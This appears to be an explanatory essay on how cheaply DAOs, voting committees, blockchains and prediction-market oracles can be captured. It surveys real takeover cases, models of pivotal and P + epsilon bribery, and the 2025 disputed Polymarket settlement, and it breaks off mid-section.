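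In March an attacker bought 40 million MFAM tokens issued by Moonwell, a lending service, for $1,808 and proposed to transfer control of its lending markets, according to BingX's *Attacker Spends $1,808 to Table Moonwell Governance Proposal Seeking Full Control*. The tokens would have cost $1,000 at the price just before the purchase, so the purchase itself raised the cost by about 80%. The Block describes the $1.08 million at stake as threatened, not lost.

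Hypernative also reports a failed takeover attempt against hyUSD, a Reserve platform token that had been dormant for over a year. An attacker proposed replacing two of its main programs with unverified code, which would have exposed about $80,000 of assets along with other tokens that holders had staked. Reserve's developers received an alert when the proposal appeared and told holders, who staked enough tokens to outvote the attacker. The attacker gave up within 24 hours. Hypernative sells the monitoring service that raised the alert, so it has a reason to present the case as a success for monitoring, but the holders' votes defeated the proposal.

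### Older cases

Beanstalk issued a *stablecoin*, a token meant to keep a steady price. On 17 April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a *flash loan*, which needs no collateral and is repaid within a single transaction, and used it to gain two thirds of the votes. An emergency rule let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately. In the text of the proposal, the attacker promised a donation to Ukraine.

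Feichtinger and colleagues estimate that the attack caused about $182 million in damage and earned the attacker about $76 million, so users lost over $100 million that the attacker did not gain. The attack required more than five times as much capital as the damage it caused, but the attacker had to supply very little of it.

The takeover attempts at Indexed Finance in November 2023 were much smaller. The project had declined after a hack two years earlier, but its DAO still controlled some tokens. The first attacker bought votes over ten hours, and the remaining holders narrowly defeated the attacker's proposal after a founder appealed for help. Six days later, a second attacker bought too many votes for the defenders to match.

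By then the holders had started their own proposal, which would have locked the assets away for ever. It was due to take effect first, and the second attacker had bought too late to vote on it. Neither side wanted that result, so they negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The holders had made the attack unprofitable by threatening to reduce the value controlled to zero, which they could do only because the timing happened to favour them.

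In July 2024, a group of token holders won a vote at Compound, a large lending service, despite active opposition. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) find that the group had gathered about 682,000 tokens in 29 wallets over four months. Members of Compound's forum had guessed about 325,000. The group's first two proposals failed, but fewer people voted against each new one. The third passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, with 82% of the votes in favour arriving between 34 and 8 minutes before the deadline. The group would have lost without the roughly 118,000 tokens it had borrowed from Compound's own lending service. Pahari and colleagues give no dollar values for the tokens or for what the proposal controlled.

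In 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun fought for control of Steem, a blockchain whose token holders elected the 20 operators, called witnesses, who ran it. He wanted to merge Steem with his own blockchain and had bought tokens equal to 30% of the supply from one of the founders. The witnesses froze those tokens, and both sides then competed for votes. Sun won after bringing in major exchanges and spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on more tokens, according to a16z crypto. This gave him control of the whole network, for which no one has published a value.

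Two attacks in 2023 relied on voters' inattention. At Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins come from, an attacker bought tokens and submitted a near copy of a proposal that voters had already approved. The copy contained a hidden difference that later let the attacker replace its contents. Synthetify's DAO had been inactive since December 2022 when an attacker bought more tokens than the three largest holders had and submitted more than 20 harmless proposals over two months. No one else voted on any of them. The attacker then submitted a proposal that took the DAO's funds, and it passed unopposed.

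### The figures side by side

Empty cells mark figures that no source establishes.

| Case | Cost of capture | Capital required | Value controlled | Amount taken | What stopped or limited the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steem, 2020 | | | | Control of the network | Witnesses froze the first tokens, but lost the later contest |
| Beanstalk, April 2022 | | About $1 billion, for one transaction | At least $182 million | About $76 million | Nothing |
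| Indexed Finance, November 2023 | | | | About $10,000, by agreement | Opposing votes, then a threat to lock up the assets |
| Compound, July 2024 | | About 682,000 tokens | | | |
| Moonwell, March 2026 | At most $1,808 | $1,808 | $1.08 million | | |
| Reserve's hyUSD, 2026 | | | Over $80,000 | Nothing | Holders outvoted the attacker |
| Token of Power, June 2026 | | | At least $1.58 million | $1.58 million | |
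| BonkDAO, July 2026 | At most $4.4 million | $4.1–4.4 million | $20.5–21.2 million | The same, at market prices | The difficulty of selling the loot |
| Term Finance, August 2026 | At most $1,220 | About $1,220 | Up to $12.45 million | About $8.5 million | Late votes saved two vaults |
| Neutron, September 2026 | At most $20,200 | $20,200 | $9.5 million | $1.8 million | Operators stopped two blockchains |
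| Hifi Finance, October 2026 | | | At least $1 million | About $1 million | |

The ratios that can be calculated are about 0.0001 for Term, 0.002 for Neutron and Moonwell, and at most 0.2 for BonkDAO. The first three would stay well below one even if the costs were wrong by a factor of 100, so errors in the news reports are unlikely to change the result. BonkDAO's ratio is less certain because the value of its treasury depends on what someone could sell it for.

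Several of these attackers won a majority cheaply but still lost some or all of the prize, because other people noticed in time and could act. Reserve's holders could still add votes after the proposal appeared, and Neutron's neighbours could stop their network. Term's depositors, by contrast, had six days' notice but could not block the proposal. BonkDAO's holders could have blocked theirs, but hardly any of them voted.

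### What a list of known attacks can show

The most systematic list is the 28 incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues sorted by method. Fourteen involved control of tokens, nine exploited voters' habits or the websites they vote through, nine exploited faults in code, and four used bribery. These total more than 28 because eight attacks combined methods. Beanstalk, for instance, involved both borrowed votes and a misleading description.

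The small number of known bribes could mean that bribery is rare, or that it is common but well hidden. Buying tokens leaves a public record on the blockchain, but a private payment to a delegate may not.

Pahari and colleagues reclassified the same 28 incidents and found 16 that different voting rules would have prevented. Six of these came from bugs in the voting software, and in the other ten an attacker acquired tokens. Five of those ten attacks failed. Pahari and colleagues credit the failures to people with the power to block a decision, though the attack on Indexed Finance failed without anyone having that power.

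Five failures in ten attempts do not establish an attacker's odds of success, because Feichtinger and colleagues found their cases by searching papers, audits, news articles, blogs and tweets, and by asking experts. These sources would probably miss a failed attempt on a forgotten DAO, or a successful one that looked like ordinary business, such as a series of overpriced contracts for a voter's friends. a16z crypto warns that an attacker could build up votes over a long period through many anonymous accounts while behaving like any other holder.

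The larger gap is the lack of data on DAOs that nobody attacked. According to QuillAudits, more than 800 DAOs use the same voting system as BonkDAO. A low ratio would be a weak predictor of attack if hundreds of them also had ratios below one and came to no harm, but a strong predictor if only a few did. A list of attacks cannot show which is true. Finding out would require calculating the ratio for a large group of DAOs at one date and then recording which of them were attacked.

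The 2026 cases have a further bias, because a theft of millions for the price of a laptop attracts press coverage. Most of the detailed accounts also come from companies that sell protection. BlockSec, QuillAudits and Halborn sell security reviews, Hypernative sells monitoring, and Nexus Mutual sells insurance against takeovers, though nobody had a policy in force for Term. The companies' figures for tokens and transfers are fairly trustworthy because anyone can check them on the blockchain, but their claims about what would have prevented an attack deserve more caution.

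A biased sample can still refute a general claim, because one counterexample is enough. Term shows that a seven-day delay and six days of public notice do not always protect a DAO, and Beanstalk shows that a very high capital requirement does not either. The sample cannot show how likely an attack is at a given ratio of cost to value controlled, or whether a ratio above one would have kept these attackers away.

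### Projects in decline

Many of the cheap targets were projects that people had stopped following. Neutron was in maintenance mode, Synthetify's DAO was inactive, hyUSD was dormant, and Indexed Finance had never recovered from its hack. Moonwell's MFAM token had fallen to $0.000025. CryptoRank's *Neutron temporarily halts services as Bitcoin yield programs get hammered* reports that Neutron's token was down to $0.0114 and still falling months before the attack.

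The price of a governance token depends largely on what people expect of the project. The assets the token governs are often ether, dollars or other tokens, which keep their value when the project fails. As the project fails, the governance token's price falls and turnout tends to drop as holders lose interest, so the cost of capture can fall much faster than the value controlled.

In a made-up example, a lending service holds $10 million of deposits, and token holders usually vote 10 million tokens worth $1 each. Ignoring resale and the effect of buying on the price, matching those votes costs $10 million, so the ratio of cost to deposits is one. The project then loses its appeal, the token falls to one cent, holders vote only a million tokens, and half the deposits leave. Matching the votes now costs $10,000 against $5 million of deposits, a ratio of 0.002, which is about the same as Neutron's.

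A quorum set as a fixed number of tokens gives little protection against takeovers, because it gets cheaper to meet as the token's price falls. Moonwell's attacker met the quorum for $1,808.

Several cases do not fit the pattern. BonkDAO's treasury consisted of its own token, so a fall in the price reduced the cost of capture and the value controlled equally. Term was launching a new version of its service in the month it was attacked, and its votes cost exactly what the underlying deposits were worth. Its customers had neglected only the voting. Compound and Steem were large, active projects, and their attackers had to gather far more tokens and overcome organized opposition.

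Token holders of a declining project can sometimes remove the incentive for a takeover themselves. When DigixDAO's treasury was worth more than all its tokens combined, its token holders voted to dissolve the organization and share out the ether. This works when the assets belong to the voters. Neutron's token holders could not have done the same, because the $9.5 million was in other projects' contracts and presumably belonged mostly to those projects' users.

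## Why bribing a group can cost less than bribing one person

In theory, bribing a committee can cost less than bribing a single official, and sometimes nothing, even though the attacker has more people to pay. Someone who decides alone will want payment for all the harm the decision does them. A committee member knows that the decision may go the same way however they vote, so they may sell their vote for much less.

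### Three neighbours and a developer

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) gives the example of three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it for a very low price and cover it with houses. Suppose the sale would leave each neighbour $10,000 worse off, and that it goes ahead if two of them vote for it. Without bribes, all three would vote no.

The developer promises each neighbour $10,100 for a yes vote, but only if exactly one other neighbour also votes yes. In other words, the developer pays only for a pivotal vote. Each neighbour then faces these gains and losses:

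| How the other two vote | You vote no | You vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | $0 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | $100 gain |
| Both yes | $10,000 loss | $10,000 loss |

For each neighbour, voting yes is never worse than voting no, and in one case it is better. So all three vote yes, no single vote decides the outcome, and the developer owes nothing. A neighbour who owned the land alone would have refused any offer below $10,000.

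The scheme can fail because neighbours who expect each other to vote no lose nothing by voting no themselves. The developer can fix this by adding $1 for any yes vote that is not pivotal. Voting yes is then better in every row of the table, and the land costs the developer $3 in bribes.

Capture therefore costs the developer almost nothing, but it still requires capital, because the neighbours have to believe that the developer could and would pay what it promised. If exactly two neighbours voted yes, the developer would owe them $20,200.

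The same reasoning weakens a common protection against corruption. If a government threatens to dismiss a regulator for approving a bad project, a company has to offer the regulator more than the job is worth. But if the government threatens to dismiss a whole panel for approving one, the price of a pivotal bribe stays at zero, because dismissal is another harm that no member expects to be able to prevent.

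### What the free bribe depends on

In the published version of the paper, Dal Bó (2007) calls the ability to reward decisive votes differently a key condition. Without it, or with different voting rules, the developer has to pay real money. For the three neighbours, the earlier version's results imply these costs:

| Situation | Approximate cost of capture |
|---|---|
| The developer can pay for pivotal votes only | $0 |
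| The developer can pay only a fixed sum per yes vote | $20,000 |
| The ballot is secret | $20,000 |
| Voting yes costs each neighbour $3,000 in reputation | $9,000 |
| The sale needs all three votes | $30,000 |

Paying a fixed sum per yes vote is expensive because the developer must fully compensate two neighbours to be sure of winning. A secret ballot makes bribery almost as expensive, because the developer can't see who voted yes and can only promise money if the sale goes through. Secrecy prevents free capture, but a developer who expects to earn $50,000 from the houses would still spend $20,000.

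Publishing the vote count weakens this protection a little. Dal Bó constructs a scheme that costs the briber almost nothing and wins over a five-member committee that votes in secret. The payments depend on how many members vote yes. The scheme works only if every member knows all the offers and reasons through the whole game correctly, which few real voters would do.

Reputation matters because a neighbour who votes yes suffers the disgrace even if that vote doesn't decide the outcome. The developer has to compensate each bribed neighbour for that disgrace, but can leave the $10,000 harm from the sale uncompensated. A small personal penalty for voting the wrong way can therefore protect a committee better than a large shared stake in the outcome.

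A secret ballot also hides votes from the people who might hold a member to account. In Dal Bó's model, secrecy makes capture more expensive as long as the personal harm from casting a bad vote is less than twice the harm from the outcome. Above that level, public and secret votes are equally expensive to buy, but public voting lets constituents remove members who sold their votes. Dal Bó uses this to explain why general elections are secret while votes in legislatures are usually public. The argument for public voting assumes that constituents can tell a good vote from a bad one.

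The neighbours could also promise each other to vote no, but once the developer has added the extra dollar, each of them still does better by breaking that promise. If a binding contract entitled every neighbour who voted no to $20,000 from each of the others, the developer would have to spend about $100,000.

Changing the voting rule can have a similar effect without any contract. Suppose the neighbours first hold a secret vote on whether the sale should need unanimous consent. If a majority can impose that rule, the developer must spend about $20,000 to stop them. If any one neighbour can impose it, the cost rises to at least $30,000, and the sale goes through only if the developer gains more than the neighbours lose. However, this also lets any one neighbour block a good proposal.

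A committee with some incorruptible members can make every other member's vote pivotal without requiring unanimity. If a third of the members would never take a bribe, a two-thirds majority rule forces an attacker to win the votes of all the rest.

The free bribe is less vulnerable to distrust. Suppose the neighbours know all the offers and ignore any set of promises that adds up to more than the developer stands to gain. The developer can still win for a few dollars as long as the project is worth more than $20,000, the combined losses of two neighbours. Looking rich therefore helps the developer, whereas in an ordinary purchase it would raise the price.

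### Paying more people in order to pay less

In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) model a buyer who can only offer a fixed bribe for a yes vote and can't make the payment depend on how other people vote. Capturing a group can still cost less than capturing one person, because members don't know how much their colleagues mind the proposal.

In their example, a proposal needs two votes out of three. It would harm each member by an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and only the member knows how much. The buyer announces the bribes publicly and wants to be certain of winning, even if the members respond in the way that is worst for the buyer.

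Suppose the buyer bribes two members. The third votes no, so if one bribed member accepts, the other's vote decides the outcome. That member's harm might be as high as 1, so the buyer has to offer each of them 1, for a total cost of 2.

Bribing all three is cheaper. Suppose each member accepts if their harm is below some cutoff *v*. Since all amounts between 0 and 1 are equally likely, *v* is also the probability that a member accepts. A member's vote is pivotal if exactly one of the other two accepts, which happens with probability 2*v*(1 − *v*). For a member whose harm is exactly *v*, the expected harm from voting yes is

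*v* × 2*v*(1 − *v*) = 2*v*²(1 − *v*)

This is highest when *v* is 2/3, where it equals 8/27, or about 0.30. If the bribe is higher than 8/27, a member at any cutoff gains by accepting, and so do members with slightly more to lose, so no cutoff is stable and everybody accepts. Three bribes of just over 8/27 cost just over 8/9 in total.

To be certain of capturing a single official with the same uncertain harm, the buyer would need to offer a bribe of 1, which is more than the buyer needs to be certain of capturing the committee of three.

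Larger committees do cost more, but not in proportion. Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that if the number of members and the number of votes needed both double, the cost less than doubles, unless the rule is unanimity. Their formula for this example gives the following figures for simple majorities:

| Members | Votes needed | Cost of bribing a bare majority | Cost of bribing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
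| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 1.30 |
| 101 | 51 | 51 | 4.04 |

A committee of 101 has about 34 times as many members as a committee of three but costs only about 4.5 times as much to bribe, because each vote in a large committee is less likely to be pivotal. If members vote one after another instead of all at once, the cost of bribing a simple majority stays below 2 however large the committee is, because early voters take the money and rely on later ones to reject the proposal. In a committee of three, though, voting in turn raises the cost from 0.89 to 1.5.

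This also works when harms are spread less evenly. For any distribution that fits the paper's assumptions, the cheapest plan is to bribe at least about 50% more members than the proposal needs, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. The more widely the harms vary, the more members the cheapest plan includes, and in the example above it includes everyone.

The result depends heavily on the offers being public. If the buyer approaches each member privately, nobody has reason to think the buyer has paid more people than necessary. Each bribed member then assumes their vote is pivotal and demands 1, so the cost of buying a majority in a group of three goes back up to 2. Illegal bribes are usually private, so the low figures probably apply better to open favours, such as a government promising investment to the districts of legislators who support a bill.

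They also apply to open threats. A buyer who threatens to punish members for voting no needs enough resources to make the threat believable, but if the threat works, everyone votes yes and the buyer punishes nobody.

### The P + epsilon attack

Voters in a Schelling game are paid for agreeing with the majority and may not care about the outcome. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes computer scientist Andrew Miller's method for bribing them for free. In the name, *P* is the reward and epsilon (ε) is the usual symbol for a very small amount.

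Suppose people vote on whether a false statement is true. Anyone who votes with the majority receives *P*, and everyone else receives nothing.

| Without a bribe | You vote "false" | You vote "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "false" | *P* | 0 |
| Most others vote "true" | 0 | *P* |

If voters expect each other to be honest, they earn more by voting honestly. An attacker promises to pay *P* + ε to everyone who votes "true", but only if "false" wins.

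| With the bribe | You vote "false" | You vote "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "false" | *P* | *P* + ε |
| Most others vote "true" | 0 | *P* |

Voting "true" now pays more whatever the others do. If everyone chooses the option that pays more, "true" wins and the attacker owes nothing. With 101 voters, a reward of $10 and a promised bribe of $11, the attacker could owe at most $550, or $11 to each of 50 losing voters. The attacker can lock that sum in a program that pays automatically, so voters don't have to trust the attacker. If "true" wins, the attacker can take the money back.

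The economist Nicolas Houy had already argued that an attacker could take over a currency controlled by its coin holders at no cost. If holders were convinced that the takeover would succeed and ruin the currency, they would sell their coins for almost nothing. Houy's attacker has to convince the holders of this, whereas in Miller's attack voters do better by taking the bribe even if they are certain that the attacker will fail, because the attacker bears the risk.

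Bitcoin has the same weakness in theory. In 2015 a *miner*, someone who runs computers that extend the ledger, earned 25 bitcoins for adding a block to the version of the ledger that prevailed, and nothing for adding one to a losing version. An attacker could have promised miners 25.01 bitcoins for working on a false version, to be paid only if that version lost. Buterin points out that Bitcoin has survived anyway, perhaps because enough people act on principle to make attackers doubt that they would win. Schelling games might survive for the same reason, but counting on this would be risky among anonymous strangers, or among AI agents that receive rewards for agreeing.

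### Replies to the attack

One defense is to require large deposits from voters, an idea Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, who designed a system of this kind. Voters in the minority lose part of their deposit, and they lose more the closer the vote is. If each of the 101 voters deposits $1,000 and the minority loses all of it in a near tie, the attacker has to promise more than $1,010 per vote and hold about $50,000 in reserve. The cost of capture is still zero if the attack succeeds, so deposits stop only attackers who lack the capital.

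Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, find another limit to deposits. They study blockchains whose operators hold stake and receive bribes for misbehaving, whether or not the attack works. Without penalties, an operator gains by taking the bribe even if all the others are honest. Slashing their deposits can remove that incentive, but everyone taking bribes remains a second stable outcome. The more an attack would reduce the token's price, the less the attacker has to spend to sustain that outcome, presumably because the forfeited deposits would be worth little anyway.

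The paper also examines bribes that the attacker pays only if the attack succeeds. With these bribes, honesty is stable even without slashing, because nobody gains by being the only one to sell. The condition attached to a bribe can therefore matter as much as the amount.

Another reply is to have the voters in each round decide who deserved a reward in the round before. To capture one round for free, an attacker would have to control every later round as well. But Buterin notes that the attacker could pay outright for a single round in the distant future. Voters in the round before it would expect the corrupt verdict and vote to suit it, voters in the round before that would expect them to do so, and so on back to the first round. Corrupting thousands of rounds would then cost little more than corrupting one.

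Voters could also agree to split their votes. If 51 of the 101 vote honestly and 50 take the bribe, the truth wins, the honest voters collect their $10 and the others collect $11 from the attacker. But no honest voter has a reason to stay honest. One who switches still gets $10 if the switch makes "false" win, and gets $11 if the truth wins anyway. If just one of the 51 switches, the attacker wins and owes nothing, so this agreement, like the neighbours', helps only if something enforces it.

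The most promising defense is a rival bribe. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that a false verdict usually costs somebody as much as it earns the attacker. The victim can also promise a bribe for honest votes. The winning side pays nothing, while the losing side has to pay everyone who voted for it, which could be almost half the voters.

According to the post, each voter would choose the side with the higher bribe, *H*, over the side with the lower one, *L*, with probability *H*/(*H* + *L*). If the attacker promises $300 and the victim $100, three quarters of the voters would side with the attacker. That split can't be stable in a large group, because the attacker would almost certainly win, and a voter could then earn $100 from the losing victim by switching sides, instead of the ordinary $10 reward. The votes would have to divide almost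 evenly, with the attacker winning about three times in four. Otherwise the attacker would owe about $15,000, for an expected loss of around $3,600.

A rival therefore makes an otherwise free attack expensive and risky, even if the rival has less money than the attacker. This protection fails when the harm is spread over many people who each lose a little, since none of them has much reason to put up the money, or when the victim finds out too late.

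A reader commenting on the post compares this to the 1985 fight over the oil company Unocal, in which Mesa Petroleum made an offer that pressed shareholders to sell and Unocal replied with a competing offer. The reader also suggests combining appeals with a fixed pot of money that the winning voters share. Some voters would then have a reason to force an appeal, hoping the attacker would run out of money and lose the next round.

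### Why small participants are cheaper to bribe

*Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) argues that spreading control among many small participants can make a system easier to capture by bribery, although people often assume the opposite. The paper studies currencies such as Bitcoin, where anyone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent payments. A successful attack might destroy the currency and with it the miners' future income, so it seems that an attacker would have to compensate them for the loss.

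Earlier work by Eric Budish put a limit on the cost by assuming that the attacker pays miners for everything they would lose. Newman's attacker pays each miner only for the loss their own participation is likely to cause.

| What the attacker pays for | Cost of bribing the miners |
|---|---|
| The miners' whole loss (Budish) | (*T* + *v*) × *R* |
| The loss each miner's own choice is likely to cause (Newman) | (*T* + *f*max × *v*) × *R* |

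Here *R* is the reward for one block, *T* is the number of blocks the attack lasts, and *v* is the number of future block rewards that miners would lose if the currency collapsed. The new term, *f*max, is the highest chance that any one of the miners the attacker needs will determine whether the attack succeeds.

Suppose that the attack lasts 2,500 blocks, that the miners would lose 158,000 future rewards, and that no miner the attacker needs has more than a 5% chance of being decisive. The first formula gives a cost of 160,500 block rewards, and the second gives 10,400. If all the miners are sure that the attack will succeed, *f*max falls to zero and the attacker only has to replace the 2,500 rewards the miners miss during the attack.

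A large miner is expensive to bribe because it has more income to lose and is more likely to decide whether the attack succeeds. Its expected loss from joining the attack therefore rises with roughly the square of its size. A miner twice as large would want about four times the bribe but contribute only twice the computing power.

Newman also works out a version in which the payments change from block to block. If miners who each had at most 5% of the computing power together held 60% of it, an attack on Bitcoin would have had an expected cost of about $310 million at 2023 prices. If miners with at most 3% each together held 80%, the expected cost would have been about $33 million. But the attacker would have to be able to pay up to $60 billion in the first case and $21 billion in the second if things went badly, and few attackers could convince miners that they would pay that much.

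The estimates are also uncertain because miners keep their share of computing power secret and the model leaves out the risk of prosecution. Slashing removes the discount for bribing small operators, because each one loses a deposit however little influence it has. Newman concludes that bribing Ethereum's operators would cost close to Budish's figure.

The cost of a bribe depends on how much each person who controls votes stands to lose, so having a few large decision-makers is not always safer. Many miners join pools, and Newman points out that a manager who earns 1% of a pool's profits has the incentives of a miner a hundredth of the pool's size. An attacker could bribe that manager cheaply and get the whole pool's computing power.

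Feichtinger and colleagues raise the same concern about delegates in DAOs, who often control far more votes than their own tokens carry and so lose little if an attack lowers the token price. But most delegates are publicly known, so if they take a bribe they could lose their reputation and future income, and could be convicted of a crime. An attacker has to compensate them for these personal risks even when their vote is not pivotal.

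### Secret vote markets and automatic bribes

An attacker who wants to buy thousands of small votes must deal with thousands of strangers. One proposed way to do this is a *Dark DAO*, a program that pays people only if they vote as instructed and hides who took part.

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues built the first working prototype of a Dark DAO, described in *DAO Decentralization* (2023). The prototype relies on special hardware that keeps its calculations private. They also prove, in a simple model, that as a DAO becomes less concentrated, bribery has to operate on a larger scale to succeed. They thought Dark DAOs could become a threat but were not one yet, because a few large holders still dominated most DAOs.

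Such a market would remove part of the protection of a secret ballot, which works because a buyer cannot check how someone voted. If voters can prove how they voted to a program that reveals nothing to anyone else, the buyer gets the evidence but the other voters and the authorities do not. Defenders would then have no warning, and a rival briber would not know there was a bribe to outbid.

Hiding the market may also make votes more expensive to buy. Louis-Sidois and Musolff's result on private offers suggests that people who can't see how many others have sold their votes will fear that their own vote is pivotal. Whoever runs a secret market might need to prove how many votes they have bought before they could buy the rest cheaply. Austgen and colleagues don't model this, because they assume that a bribe must cover everything a voter loses from the outcome.

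Other programs bribe people in the open. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) presents and tests three for Ethereum. One pays operators to support a rival version of recent records, another pays them to leave the network, and the third auctions influence over the random numbers that decide who adds the next blocks. Ethereum does not punish any of these actions with slashing. Each program holds the money and pays as soon as it receives proof, so neither side has to trust the other.

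Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that an attacker could replace a recent Ethereum block by offering bribes of less than 0.09 ether, or about $334, if enough of the network's operators were willing to take the money. Those operators had about $115 billion at stake at the time. Comparing the two figures is a little unfair, because replacing one recent block is worth far less than controlling the network. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues accept that the full stake is a reasonable measure of protection against a long-term takeover.

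### How often attackers use bribes

Bribery of this kind seems uncommon so far. It played a part in only four of the 28 incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues catalogued, even though their definition includes renting votes as well as paying people to change them. In 2024 they knew of no active Dark DAO.

They also examined Paladin Lending, an open market where token holders rent out their votes for a fee. Unlike borrowing tokens, renting votes there doesn't require collateral. But the market held too few tokens for anyone to take over a DAO by this route alone.

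These figures could miss the cheapest attacks. A successful P + epsilon attack or pivotal bribe involves no payment, so investigators who look for payments will find nothing. But the promise is harder to hide, because it has to reach and convince many voters.

Attackers have more often tried to get hold of tokens than to bribe voters, perhaps because a briber has to find the voters, explain a strange offer and rely on them to act on it, and any one of them could warn the others. Someone buying tokens needs only a willing seller, who does not have to know about the attack.

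## How to measure what a decision controls

A DAO's treasury is fairly easy to value because anyone can read its balance on the blockchain. But most decisions affect things the decision-makers don't hold, and people can then easily confuse the funds a mechanism holds, the assets elsewhere that depend on its rulings, the amount an attacker can extract, and the harm to everyone else.

Suppose a city inspector must decide whether a new apartment building is safe. The builder used too little steel, and fixing this would cost $400,000.

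| Quantity | In this example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Funds the mechanism holds | The inspection fee | $1,000 |
| Assets elsewhere that rely on the ruling | The building | $50 million |
| Value the attacker can extract | The repairs the builder avoids | $400,000 |
| Harm to everyone else | Deaths, injuries and lost homes if the building collapses | $300 million |

If the inspector would approve the building for $100,000, the bribe is worth offering because the builder gains $300,000 by paying it. The bribe is 100 times the fee and 1/500 of the building's value, but neither ratio predicts what the builder will do.

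The harm matters when deciding how much to spend on protection. If the building has a 5% chance of collapsing, the expected harm is $15 million, and the city could reasonably spend much more than $400,000 to prevent a false approval. A saboteur who wants the building to collapse would be seeking the harm itself.

### The Ukraine mineral deal

On the betting platform Polymarket, people trade shares in the outcomes of events. According to Polymarket, a winning share pays $1 and a losing share pays nothing. Someone has to rule on what happened, and for most questions Polymarket relies on UMA, a separate project with its own token. A proposer submits an answer with a deposit, typically $750 according to NexusFi, and the answer stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. Disputes can go to a vote of people who have staked UMA tokens, whether or not they have money in the bet.

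In March 2025 this system settled a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main example of a failed settlement. No qualifying agreement existed, but somebody proposed "yes", somebody else challenged it, and UMA's voters accepted the proposal. The bet had attracted about $7 million in trading. According to CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Faces Backlash as $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Bet Resolves Incorrectly*, the market's implied chance of a deal jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March.

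Reports differ on who swung the vote. ForkLog repeats journalist Colin Wu's claim that one holder cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of all votes, through three accounts. Coinlive, citing CoinDesk, blames a wallet named BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million tokens. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the votes, 1.3 million would be 6.5%. Both reports could be true if that wallet was one of the three accounts. Either way, the holder fell well short of a majority, so many other voters must also have chosen "yes", perhaps because they expected that side to win.

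It is also unclear whether the holder made money. Wu said the holder did but named no sum, while others reported that nobody had profited much. Someone who bought shares at 9 cents would have gained 91 cents on each, so a profit of $1 million would have required about 1.1 million shares and enough people willing to sell at that price. The $7 million is a poor guide to the possible profit because it measures trading volume, which counts a share again each time it changes hands.

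The cost is just as uncertain. Writing about another dispute, CryptoRank valued 23 million staked UMA tokens at $25 million. At that price, 5 million tokens would be worth about $5.4 million, but the holder kept the tokens, so this was capital and not an expense. CryptoRank also reports that UMA slashes only a small part of the stake for malicious votes, and that staked tokens earned 21% a year. The cost of capture may therefore have been close to zero.

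Polymarket refused to refund the losing bettors. It admitted that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, which had said it was too early to settle the bet, but maintained that "this wasn't a market failure", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. This defence has some logic because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the winning answer is correct by definition once a vote is final. But by that standard no vote could be wrong, however the winning side got its votes. Polymarket also promised to prevent a recurrence, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the market hadn't failed.

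### What changed afterward

In May 2025, UMA began showing Polymarket's clarifications in the application where UMA token holders vote. In August, the token holders adopted a larger change that let only approved addresses propose answers (The Block, *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, 2025). The first 37 addresses belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, and to users with a record of accurate proposals.

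UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. By November the list of proposers had grown to 177 addresses. These are UMA's own figures, and the percentages compare only two months. The change mainly addressed honest mistakes. Anyone could still dispute an answer and token holders still made the final decision, so buying the vote cost no less than before.

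Disputes also became more common again as Polymarket grew. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports more than 1,150 disputed markets by mid-May 2026, already more than in all of 2025. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

That same month, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited a new contract linking UMA to the second version of Polymarket. Only a trusted operator can record a final result through this contract, and Polymarket's administrator or arbitrator can settle a market that gets stuck on UMA's side. These powers might help stop a corrupt ruling, but an attacker could also try to bribe or deceive the few people who hold them. OpenZeppelin assumes these people are honest, so its audit gives no evidence of what corrupting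 them would cost.

### Outside bets

A voting system can count its voters' tokens but usually cannot detect what else they stand to gain. Chepkova summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. One such voter, known as Scout, defended the practice, arguing that people with no stake in a question know too little to judge it.

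A single bet can give a trader a strong incentive to bribe voters. In June 2026, UMA's voters had to decide whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by the end of May. It had, but it announced the sale a day after the deadline. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) mentions a trader who had paid $19,610 for shares that would pay about $200,000 if the answer was "yes". The trader could have paid voters almost that much for a "yes" and still ended up better off than if the bet lost, since the stake was already spent. There is no sign that the trader tried this, and the voters chose "no".

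Liu and colleagues propose a rule for how much stake should back a ruling:

required stake = attacker's possible gain / share of votes needed to win

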